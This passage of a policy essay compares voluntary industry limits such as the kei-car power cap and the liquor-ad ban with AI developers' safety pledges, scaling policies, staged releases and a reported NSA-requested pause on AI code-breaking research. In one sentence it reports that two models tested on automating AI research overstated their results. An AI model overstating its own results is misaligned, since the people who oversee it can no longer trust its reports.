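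The best-known exception was the F4 R 312 of 2007, which MV Agusta, a small Italian company, named after its claimed top speed of 312 km/h. Like Caterham in the kei class, MV Agusta sold too few vehicles to threaten the large makers, whose road bikes have generally stayed close to 300 km/h.

### American carmakers and racing

Racing helped sell cars in America in the 1950s. Ford, Chevrolet and Pontiac all backed teams in NASCAR, the main stock-car series, in 1956, and Chrysler's sales boomed partly because a team was winning with its cars, according to Speed Sport's *NASCAR In 1957* (2023). But racing was expensive, and people were questioning its safety.

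In June 1957 the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the American carmakers' trade body, unanimously resolved to withdraw from stock-car racing and to drop any advertising that suggested speed. Its members would no longer enter cars at Daytona Beach or provide the pace car for the Indianapolis 500. Time magazine attributed the vote to the cost of racing and wrote that the makers had curbed the race "at least publicly".

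*Time* was right to be careful, because the makers kept racing in secret. A Ford official later said they had worked "out of seemingly abandoned warehouses on the outskirts of town", according to Sports Illustrated's *Someone Up There Said Let's Race and Lo Ford Came Flying* (1967). The makers also sold racing parts to the public as optional equipment, and racing drivers bought them. The resolution set no number to separate racing parts from ordinary options, so a company could help racing teams and still say it was complying.

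In April 1962 Paul Rogers, a member of the House Commerce Committee, complained of growing signs that the makers were violating their good-faith agreement. Ford openly left it two months later. Speed Sport's *NASCAR In 1962* quotes the announcement by Henry Ford II, who was both chairman of Ford and president of the association. He said some companies' divisions, including Ford's own, had interpreted the resolution "more and more freely". Sports Illustrated's blunter explanation was that Ford was tired of losing to rivals who also claimed not to be racing.

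General Motors began to enforce the 1957 resolution on its own divisions in early 1963, after Ford had withdrawn from it. The usual explanation is that General Motors, which sold more vehicles than all other American carmakers combined, feared an antitrust case. *GM's Infamous Racing Ban of 1963*, an enthusiast's article that draws on documents and newspapers from the time, suggests that this may not have been the only reason. Either way, the company's reasons for restraint didn't depend on what Ford did.

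### Liquor advertising on radio and television

American distillers kept their limit far longer. They kept liquor ads off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, although no federal law banned them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prohibiting Television Advertising of Alcoholic Beverages*.

As with the kei limit, nobody seems to have recorded the reasons for the ban. The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* found no documented history of its origin. The Distilled Spirits Council's *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* traces the industry's voluntary rules to the months after Prohibition ended in 1933, when distillers had recently seen the government close their whole business. Congress kept up the pressure with six sets of hearings on alcohol advertising between 1948 and 1954,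 according to the Congressional Research Service (1985), and by 1985 a coalition of groups was lobbying for a ban on all broadcast advertising of alcohol.

Nobody could break the limit secretly, since an advertisement is useless unless people see it. "No advertisements" is also as clear as a limit can be, like Schelling's "no gas".

Beer and wine companies had never joined the distillers' voluntary ban on television advertising. Brewers used television to take customers from distillers between the 1970s and the 1990s, according to Bourbon Plus' *Did You Know Liquor Ads Were Once Banned?*. By 1996, liquor sales had been falling for 15 years. Brewers' television advertising was probably not the only cause, but each year the distillers had more reason to want to advertise on television themselves.

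Seagram, one of the largest distillers, tested the ban before it broke it openly:

- **Autumn 1995.** An advertising agency offered a possible campaign for Absolut vodka, a Seagram brand, to CNN, Comedy Central and other cable channels, according to Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads*.
- **March 1996.** Seagram advertised its Crown Royal whisky on cable during an equestrian event that few people watched.
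- **June 1996.** It showed the same advertisement on an NBC station in Corpus Christi, Texas. It argued that the ban was unfair because beer and wine faced no restrictions, according to Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996). About 100 people called the company, with mixed opinions.
- **September 1996.** The advertisements were also running after 9 p.m. on a station in the Boston area, according to Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*.
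- **7 November 1996.** The Distilled Spirits Council announced that it would lift the ban for everyone and replace it with 26 guidelines.

The process took about eight months from the first advertisement. The council didn't try to punish Seagram, and in October its president was already telling reporters that the industry had a right to advertise on television.

The government objected but didn't restore the ban. Clinton (1997), in *Letter to the Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission*, praised the distillers' past restraint and asked the broadcasting regulator for help. The television networks had more effect. ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox were still refusing liquor advertisements in April 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998), so Seagram had to use independent stations in smaller markets. Much of the limit therefore survived for a time after the distillers abandoned it, because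 the networks controlled access to viewers and had their own reasons to keep it.

### The pause on recombinant DNA experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from two sources. Some worried they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of scientists at MIT, and they wrote an open letter asking colleagues everywhere to suspend some of these experiments until an international conference could assess the risks.

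*Science* published the letter on 26 July. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, the first in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that every experiment's design should include containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued official guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them in December 1978, and the burden of proof began to shift to those who wanted special precautions, according to *Asilomar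 Across the Atlantic*.

The scientists' motives partly resembled the carmakers'. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg recalling that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Restraining themselves first gave them a chance to shape the rules.

Pausing research delayed its benefits, as some scientists pointed out. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Francis Black of Yale had warned at an earlier meeting in 1973 that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. But a delay of a few months until a planned conference is much easier to accept than one with no end date. A scientist who broke the moratorium would also have gained little without publishing the result, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

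Some money was at stake too. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, which the technique made possible, was founded in 1976. If the scientists had already been running rival companies with products to sell, they might have found it harder to stop.

### Which conditions made the difference?

The entries below are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

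| | Cars, 250 km/h | Motorcycles, 300 km/h | Racing | Liquor advertising | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A breach gains little | At first, then less so | Yes | No | At first, then no | Yes, for a few months |
| Rivals detect a breach fast | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if published |
| Penalty or shared loss | Autobahn speed limit | Laws and import bans | Weak | Legal ban, less likely by 1996 | Strict rules for research |
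| Few, lasting parties | Yes, without Porsche | Yes | Yes | Yes, without brewers | No |
| Obvious number | 250 km/h | 300 km/h | None | Zero | None, but listed experiments |
| Other ways to compete | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authority in the background | German government | European lawmakers | Congress | Congress | NIH |
| Result | About 17 years, then paid exemptions | Since 2000, with few exceptions | Five years of secret breaches | 60 years on radio, 48 on television | Seven months, then official guidelines |

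All five groups could compete in other ways, and all had some authority in the background, so neither condition can explain the different results. Fear of a law seems to be a common reason to start a limit, but it didn't determine how long the limit lasted. An authority can also threaten cooperation. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW, Audi, Porsche and Volkswagen for colluding over emissions technology.

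The number of parties didn't determine whether a limit held, either. A handful of American carmakers cheated on their agreement for five years, while a much larger group of biologists kept theirs.

The size of the gain from breaking a limit best distinguishes the limits that lasted from those that failed. The gain was large from the start for the racing resolution, which never really worked. It grew over time for the German carmakers and the distillers, and both groups eventually gave way. It has stayed small for motorcycle makers, whose limit has mostly held. Visibility also mattered, since the racing resolution was the only limit that companies could break secretly for years. But visibility wasn't enough to save the distillers' ban, which Seagram broke openly on television.

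In both cases where the gain from breaking the limit grew, the pressure came from competitors who had never joined. Porsche's cars had no speed limiter and brewers could advertise, just as importers could sell cars with more than 280 PS in Japan. The motorcycle agreement included European and Japanese makers, so no large rival was outside it. A limit among a few companies is therefore weaker than it looks if their customers can easily buy from a company that hasn't joined.

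The German and American cases also ended similarly. A member tried a small exception that few people would notice, such as a handful of Audis or one advertisement during a horse show. When nothing bad happened, that member went further and others followed. By then many members seemed to want open competition, so the threat of it could hardly deter a breach.

Five cases are too few to test seven conditions properly, especially when the person judging each condition already knows how the case ended. The cases are also a biased sample, much as Stigler warned about known cartels. People remember the moratorium because everyone observed it and the distillers' ban because Seagram broke it publicly, so the mix of results here is very weak evidence of how often informal limits succeed.

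Some of the successful limits may also have required less restraint than their length suggests. Few riders have anywhere to use more than 300 km/h, so motorcycle makers might not have gone much faster anyway. Few American homes had a television when the distillers gave up advertising on it in 1948, so the ban probably made little difference to them until television became the best way to reach drinkers. The period of real restraint was therefore probably much shorter than 48 years. BMW's price list is better evidence of real restraint, because it shows that people will pay to have the limit removed.

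## What limits have AI developers set for themselves, and have they kept them?

AI developers have written safety policies, signed pledges and held back products. These are often all called voluntary limits, but only some resemble the kei limit. One developer sets a company policy for itself and can rewrite it alone. A parallel pledge is a promise that several developers make in the same words, usually at a government's invitation, and each developer's promise doesn't depend on what the others do. In a mutual understanding, each developer holds back because it expects its rivals to do the same, and would reconsider if they stopped.

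The kei makers' behaviour is most consistent with a mutual understanding, although there is no record of how it began. Company policies and parallel pledges are common among AI developers, but nobody has documented a mutual understanding among them that limits frontier capability. A pause in code-breaking research in late 2026 came close in some respects.

### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Google and Anthropic both had working chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but neither had made one generally available. Google had demonstrated its conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021. CNBC reported that in December 2022 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because wrong answers posed a greater "reputational risk" to Google.

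Anthropic, by contrast, delayed releasing its model Claude because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay published in March 2023, it wrote that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By the time of the essay, it had begun to offer Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

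This restraint ended within four months of ChatGPT's release. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public a week later. By comparison, the American distillers' ban on television advertising lasted about eight months after Seagram's first advertisement.

There is no sign that the two companies relied on each other's restraint, though from outside they might have seemed to share a limit, as the kei makers do. One was protecting its reputation, and the other, Anthropic, was trying not to speed up a race. OpenAI had never joined in, much like Porsche when other German makers limited their cars to 250 km/h. Anthropic's restraint did depend on what its rivals had released, since a chatbot no better than the public ones does little to speed one up. But Anthropic set that condition privately, so it was not an understanding with its rivals.

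### Pledges to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models by attacking them, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

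None of these commitments requires a company to stop at any level of capability. They are still useful evidence of whether developers keep their promises when the law doesn't force them to.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave a company a point only if its own publications showed that it met the indicator.

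The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, the equivalent of 25 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, or four indicators. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points in that area, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and publishing security details could help an attacker. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security hardly develop models of their own. High scores have weaknesses too, because some indicators are vague, such as whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams or advances AI safety research. A company could also have earned many of its points by doing what it already planned to do.

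The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. Regular contact among rivals may have helped, as it may have helped the kei makers on JAMA's committee. But they were also some of the largest companies on the list, with the most staff to write reports.

The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept their pledges. The pledges resembled the American carmakers' 1957 resolution against racing, which was also too vague to enforce. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had described shortfalls earlier. Several people nonetheless told the publication that the pledges were a good first step, because voluntary measures are faster and more flexible than legislation.

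### From Seoul to Paris

The pledges developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 come closer to a limit on capability. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and developers from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

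However, each company could choose its own thresholds, as if every kei car maker had promised to respect a power limit and then picked the figure itself. Companies had also already done some of what they pledged to do. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities that it had published after the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

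Governments and companies had intended to agree on common thresholds at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to TVC News, the summit focused on developing the AI industry instead, and Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity".

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from risk management. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies did not specify the level of capability at which they would pause development, the detail most relevant to a comparison with the kei limit. The grades measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether the companies followed them.

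The latest pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, has no common risk limits or deadlines either. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts may prove the most useful part, because rivals would have to guess less about each other's failures.

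The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the White House and Seoul pledges, so even these mild promises now have less consistent support among the largest developers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic unilaterally made one of the clearest promises of restraint by any frontier developer. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise covered both development and release, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

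The policy set no fixed limit on how capable Anthropic's models could become. Anthropic could keep making them more capable as long as its safety work kept up.

Some of the policy worked. Anthropic (2026) writes that having to comply with it pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using that level of safeguards in May 2025. It also writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that governments later drew on such policies for new laws. Its list of successes does not include a pause, so the promise may never have forced Anthropic to stop training a model.

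Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

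Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, stronger models are available. Kei car makers don't have this problem, because an engine's power is easy to measure.

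Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Some safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls it "currently not possible" to secure model weights against the most capable states' top-priority operations. The company could have guaranteed compliance by defining the later levels loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

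Anthropic offered more openness in place of the promise. It would publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It would also publish safety goals and grade its own progress toward them, though it doesn't regard them as hard commitments.

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them now think no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. He also asks why any other company should promise what Anthropic can't.

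The critics have a strong case, since a promise to pause is only worth something if the company keeps it when competition makes that difficult. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly and before reaching the most demanding levels. The American carmakers broke their 1957 resolution in secret.

### What if a rival is less careful?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each said in published policies what they might do if other developers take fewer precautions. The versions below are the 2025 policies in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out these clauses, and Anthropic's 2026 revision.

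| Policy | What rivals do | How the developer may respond |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own requirements, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | May not adopt some of its own |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None will soon match its highly capable model | Will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
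| Anthropic, February 2026 | All those at the frontier can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to relaxing its safeguards. It would first confirm that the rival's release had changed the risks and that its own adjustment would not meaningfully add to them. Google DeepMind's clause is looser and is based on the argument that some protections do little for society unless every developer with similar models adopts them. That is reasonable for security against theft, for example, because a thief who can't steal one company's model could steal another's.

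Under such clauses, one careless company can lead several others to loosen their policies at once. Each company that then lowers its safeguards gives the rest another reason to do the same. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

Anthropic's older policy was more conditional than its critics and its own later account suggest. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version adds a promise to delay if rivals are careful, which OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses lack. A player in a stag hunt behaves the same way, cooperating if the others do.

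But Anthropic has not committed to any delay in the most likely situation, where several developers are close together and at least one of them has poor safeguards. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The appendix on competitors was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

These clauses have some elements of a mutual understanding, because each company has told the others how it might respond to them. But the companies haven't agreed on what counts as careful, or on how a company could prove it is being careful.

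### Slower releases and missing data

Developers also held back some abilities in 2026 without a shared written agreement. In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at hacking, to the general public. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

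Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public about two months later, on 9 June. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI did something similar that September, announcing that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit access to its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, or both may have reacted separately to the same danger. Both companies were also preparing to go public and had to reassure governments and investors.

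Such releases limit who can use a model, but not what AI can do. They work like the speed limiter on a fast BMW, where the maker has already built the faster car and decides which customers may use its full speed. Rivals learn that the capability is within reach, and the developer keeps the stronger version for itself and its chosen partners. A delay can still help a lot by giving defenders time to fix their systems.

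It is also hard to tell how much of this restraint was voluntary. Newsday (2026) reported that in June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful AI. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A company that seems to be holding a model back by choice may therefore be doing what officials want, which could also explain the kei limit.

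The Chinese developer Moonshot went further than limiting access by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, to make the model less useful to attackers. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

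Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so anyone can download and run the model. Moonshot could not have relied on restricting access to trusted testers, because a developer cannot control who uses a model once its weights are public. Removing training data lowers the model's ability, but users with enough skill and computing power can train it back in. Moonshot made the decision itself, and there is no sign that it depended on other developers doing the same.

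### The pause on code-breaking research

In late 2026, several companies did stop work related to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. VandeHei reports that private talks between the administration and the frontier developers had begun that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

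The public learned of the danger on 2 December, when the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The same day, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and five other technology companies called on organisations to switch as soon as possible, according to Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards so that their models, including those for internal use,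 would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

This was a change for Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* openly described two new attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other was on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time, which probably made them safer to publish.

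The joint statement announced no pause, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But according to a Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

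These reports rely on unnamed sources and differ on some points. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, places the order to stop just before the warning of 2 December, which is later than the pauses he describes. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

#### Was it administrative guidance?

The NSA's request looks a lot like a Japanese ministry's administrative guidance. None of the reports names a law that required the companies to stop, but the companies had good reason to cooperate because they need the government's goodwill when they release a model. VandeHei compares the NSA's reviews of models to "a secret regulatory regime". Kei makers likewise depend on officials for model approvals and low taxes.

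The companies may also have agreed with the request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such sensitive work and who sees the results. But he described encryption as a special case, so his remark is weak evidence that he would accept a similar request about AI capability in general.

A pause in research is much harder to check than the power of a kei car. Research that doesn't appear in a catalogue may still be going on, and none of the reports explains how the NSA or a rival could confirm that it had stopped. One part of the joint statement is easier to test, because any company can ask a rival's public model for help with an attack on encryption and see whether it refuses. It can't test the rival's internal models this way.

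The NSA also can't expect Chinese developers to follow its request, whereas a Japanese ministry could make a request of every company that sold kei cars in Japan. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated by the pause. Wheatley reports a concern that Chinese developers would use the pause to catch up, since some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". The distillers had a similar problem with brewers, who never joined their ban.

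#### Was it a mutual understanding?

The three companies may have paused without any understanding among themselves, each responding to the NSA regardless of what its rivals did. If the reported dates are right, Anthropic stopped about a month before Google and OpenAI, so it did not wait for its closest competitors. The NSA may have assured each company that the others would stop too, but no one has reported that it did.

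The joint statement is better evidence of coordination, because two rivals announced the same restrictions on the same day. But neither company made its restrictions depend on the other's, and neither set an end date. The restrictions also covered only one narrow field, so both companies could keep improving their models in every other field.

The kei limit could have started in much the same way, with an official speaking to each maker and the makers only later coming to expect restraint from one another. The AI companies' pause is far better documented after a few weeks than the kei limit is after more than 35 years, though the companies have confirmed only part of it.

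The pause may soon become formal. According to Reuters, the NSA has shown the companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limit what commercial models can find. The agency is also considering a right to see significant discoveries first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Experts doubt the plan would work, partly because many of the companies' researchers are foreign and might have to leave work they started.

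If the rules become binding, they will replace a short voluntary pause, just as official guidelines replaced the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Mutual restraint would face a better test if the NSA withdrew its request. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then stayed away from code-breaking research because each expected the others to do the same, frontier developers would have their first clear mutual understanding.

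## Do the conditions behind the kei limit exist among AI developers?

If the NSA did withdraw its request, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have no equivalent of the engine rating that lets kei carmakers check each other, or of the tax break those carmakers could all lose. The seven conditions that help rivals keep a limit can help us judge how well the three companies' restraint would last and whether a wider limit on frontier capability could work.

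### What would a developer gain by breaking a limit?

Only 7% of new kei buyers said power had mattered to them, so a kei maker gives up few sales by stopping at 64 PS. AI developers would give up much more by limiting capability, because it is the main thing they sell.

Anthropic's revenue shows how much customers will pay for it. The company took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a Fortune report on the filing for its planned share sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to customers disliking several versions of Claude Opus and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a developer can lose a lot of business within months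 because a rival has a better model.

Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due within 12 months at $70 billion. At its third-quarter rate, the company would take in $68 billion a year, which is less than the amount due in the coming year and about one-thirteenth of the total. Anthropic needs to keep growing, and holding its models at today's level would make that harder.

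Anthropic could hold back despite these bills. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it could use much of the new computing to serve customers with its existing models. A company that held back alone could lose heavily as customers left for a stronger model, but Anthropic wouldn't face that loss if every developer held back.

Anthropic has nonetheless done that briefly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company mainly wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because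 American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, Anthropic gave up half of one. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other companies to do the same, but the company didn't wait for them.

The temptation to break a limit would also grow with time. Suppose developers agreed not to train a model better than today's best. Like the kei makers in 1990, they would at first give up nothing they already had. But their researchers would keep finding better training methods, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that this unused progress would accumulate. A company that broke the limit could then quickly return to near the old trend. Others could leak or steal the methods. Rivals could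 also respond quickly by using their own accumulated progress, but only if they noticed in time.

#### Could a lead become permanent?

Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that a company could gain a decisive advantage by automating AI research before its rivals do.

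With an advantage like that, the usual argument for restraint in repeated games would fail. If a carmaker in the example could break the agreement and permanently earn 12 a year instead of the 10 it earns from restraint, restraint would be less profitable however much it valued future profits, and its rivals could do nothing to punish it.

The best evidence that progress is speeding up comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early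 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of better training methods as early as 2027.

But the acceleration may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of human research at once. The curve fits this account, since Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The same post reports a concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, though it expresses doubt about this.

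Epoch AI tested automated research directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result from two case studies, in each of which agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected what they produced.

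AI already greatly speeds up the engineering side of research. Anthropic has said its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and an analysis in METR's *Notes* infers that coding agents alone make individual researchers there more than twice as productive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI could already automate a major component of AI research and development.

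For now, AI probably speeds up every leading developer without letting any one of them pull far ahead of the others. Leads among released models have been short. In Epoch AI's index of general capability, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro took the record on 18 November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later. This could change quickly. The models that failed Epoch AI's test are already several months old, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 30% chance that Google will report by late 2027 that a model has crossed one of Google's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. Even a modest chance of a permanent lead could tempt a developer to try for one, because the gain may outweigh everything it would lose if the attempt failed.

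### Is there an obvious number?

No test bench can measure an AI model's capability, because capability is a mixture of many abilities that don't improve together. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures of capability and didn't find it in one of them, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. A limit therefore has to use a stand-in for capability.

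#### Pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes pretraining loss as a measure for comparing developers. A model reads a text piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. Its loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)

where N is the number of pieces and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is e to the power L. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one third would have a perplexity of 3, as if it were choosing blindly among three options.

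Loss gives one number per model, and it has fallen as models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and hacking. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and behaving well. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

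| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
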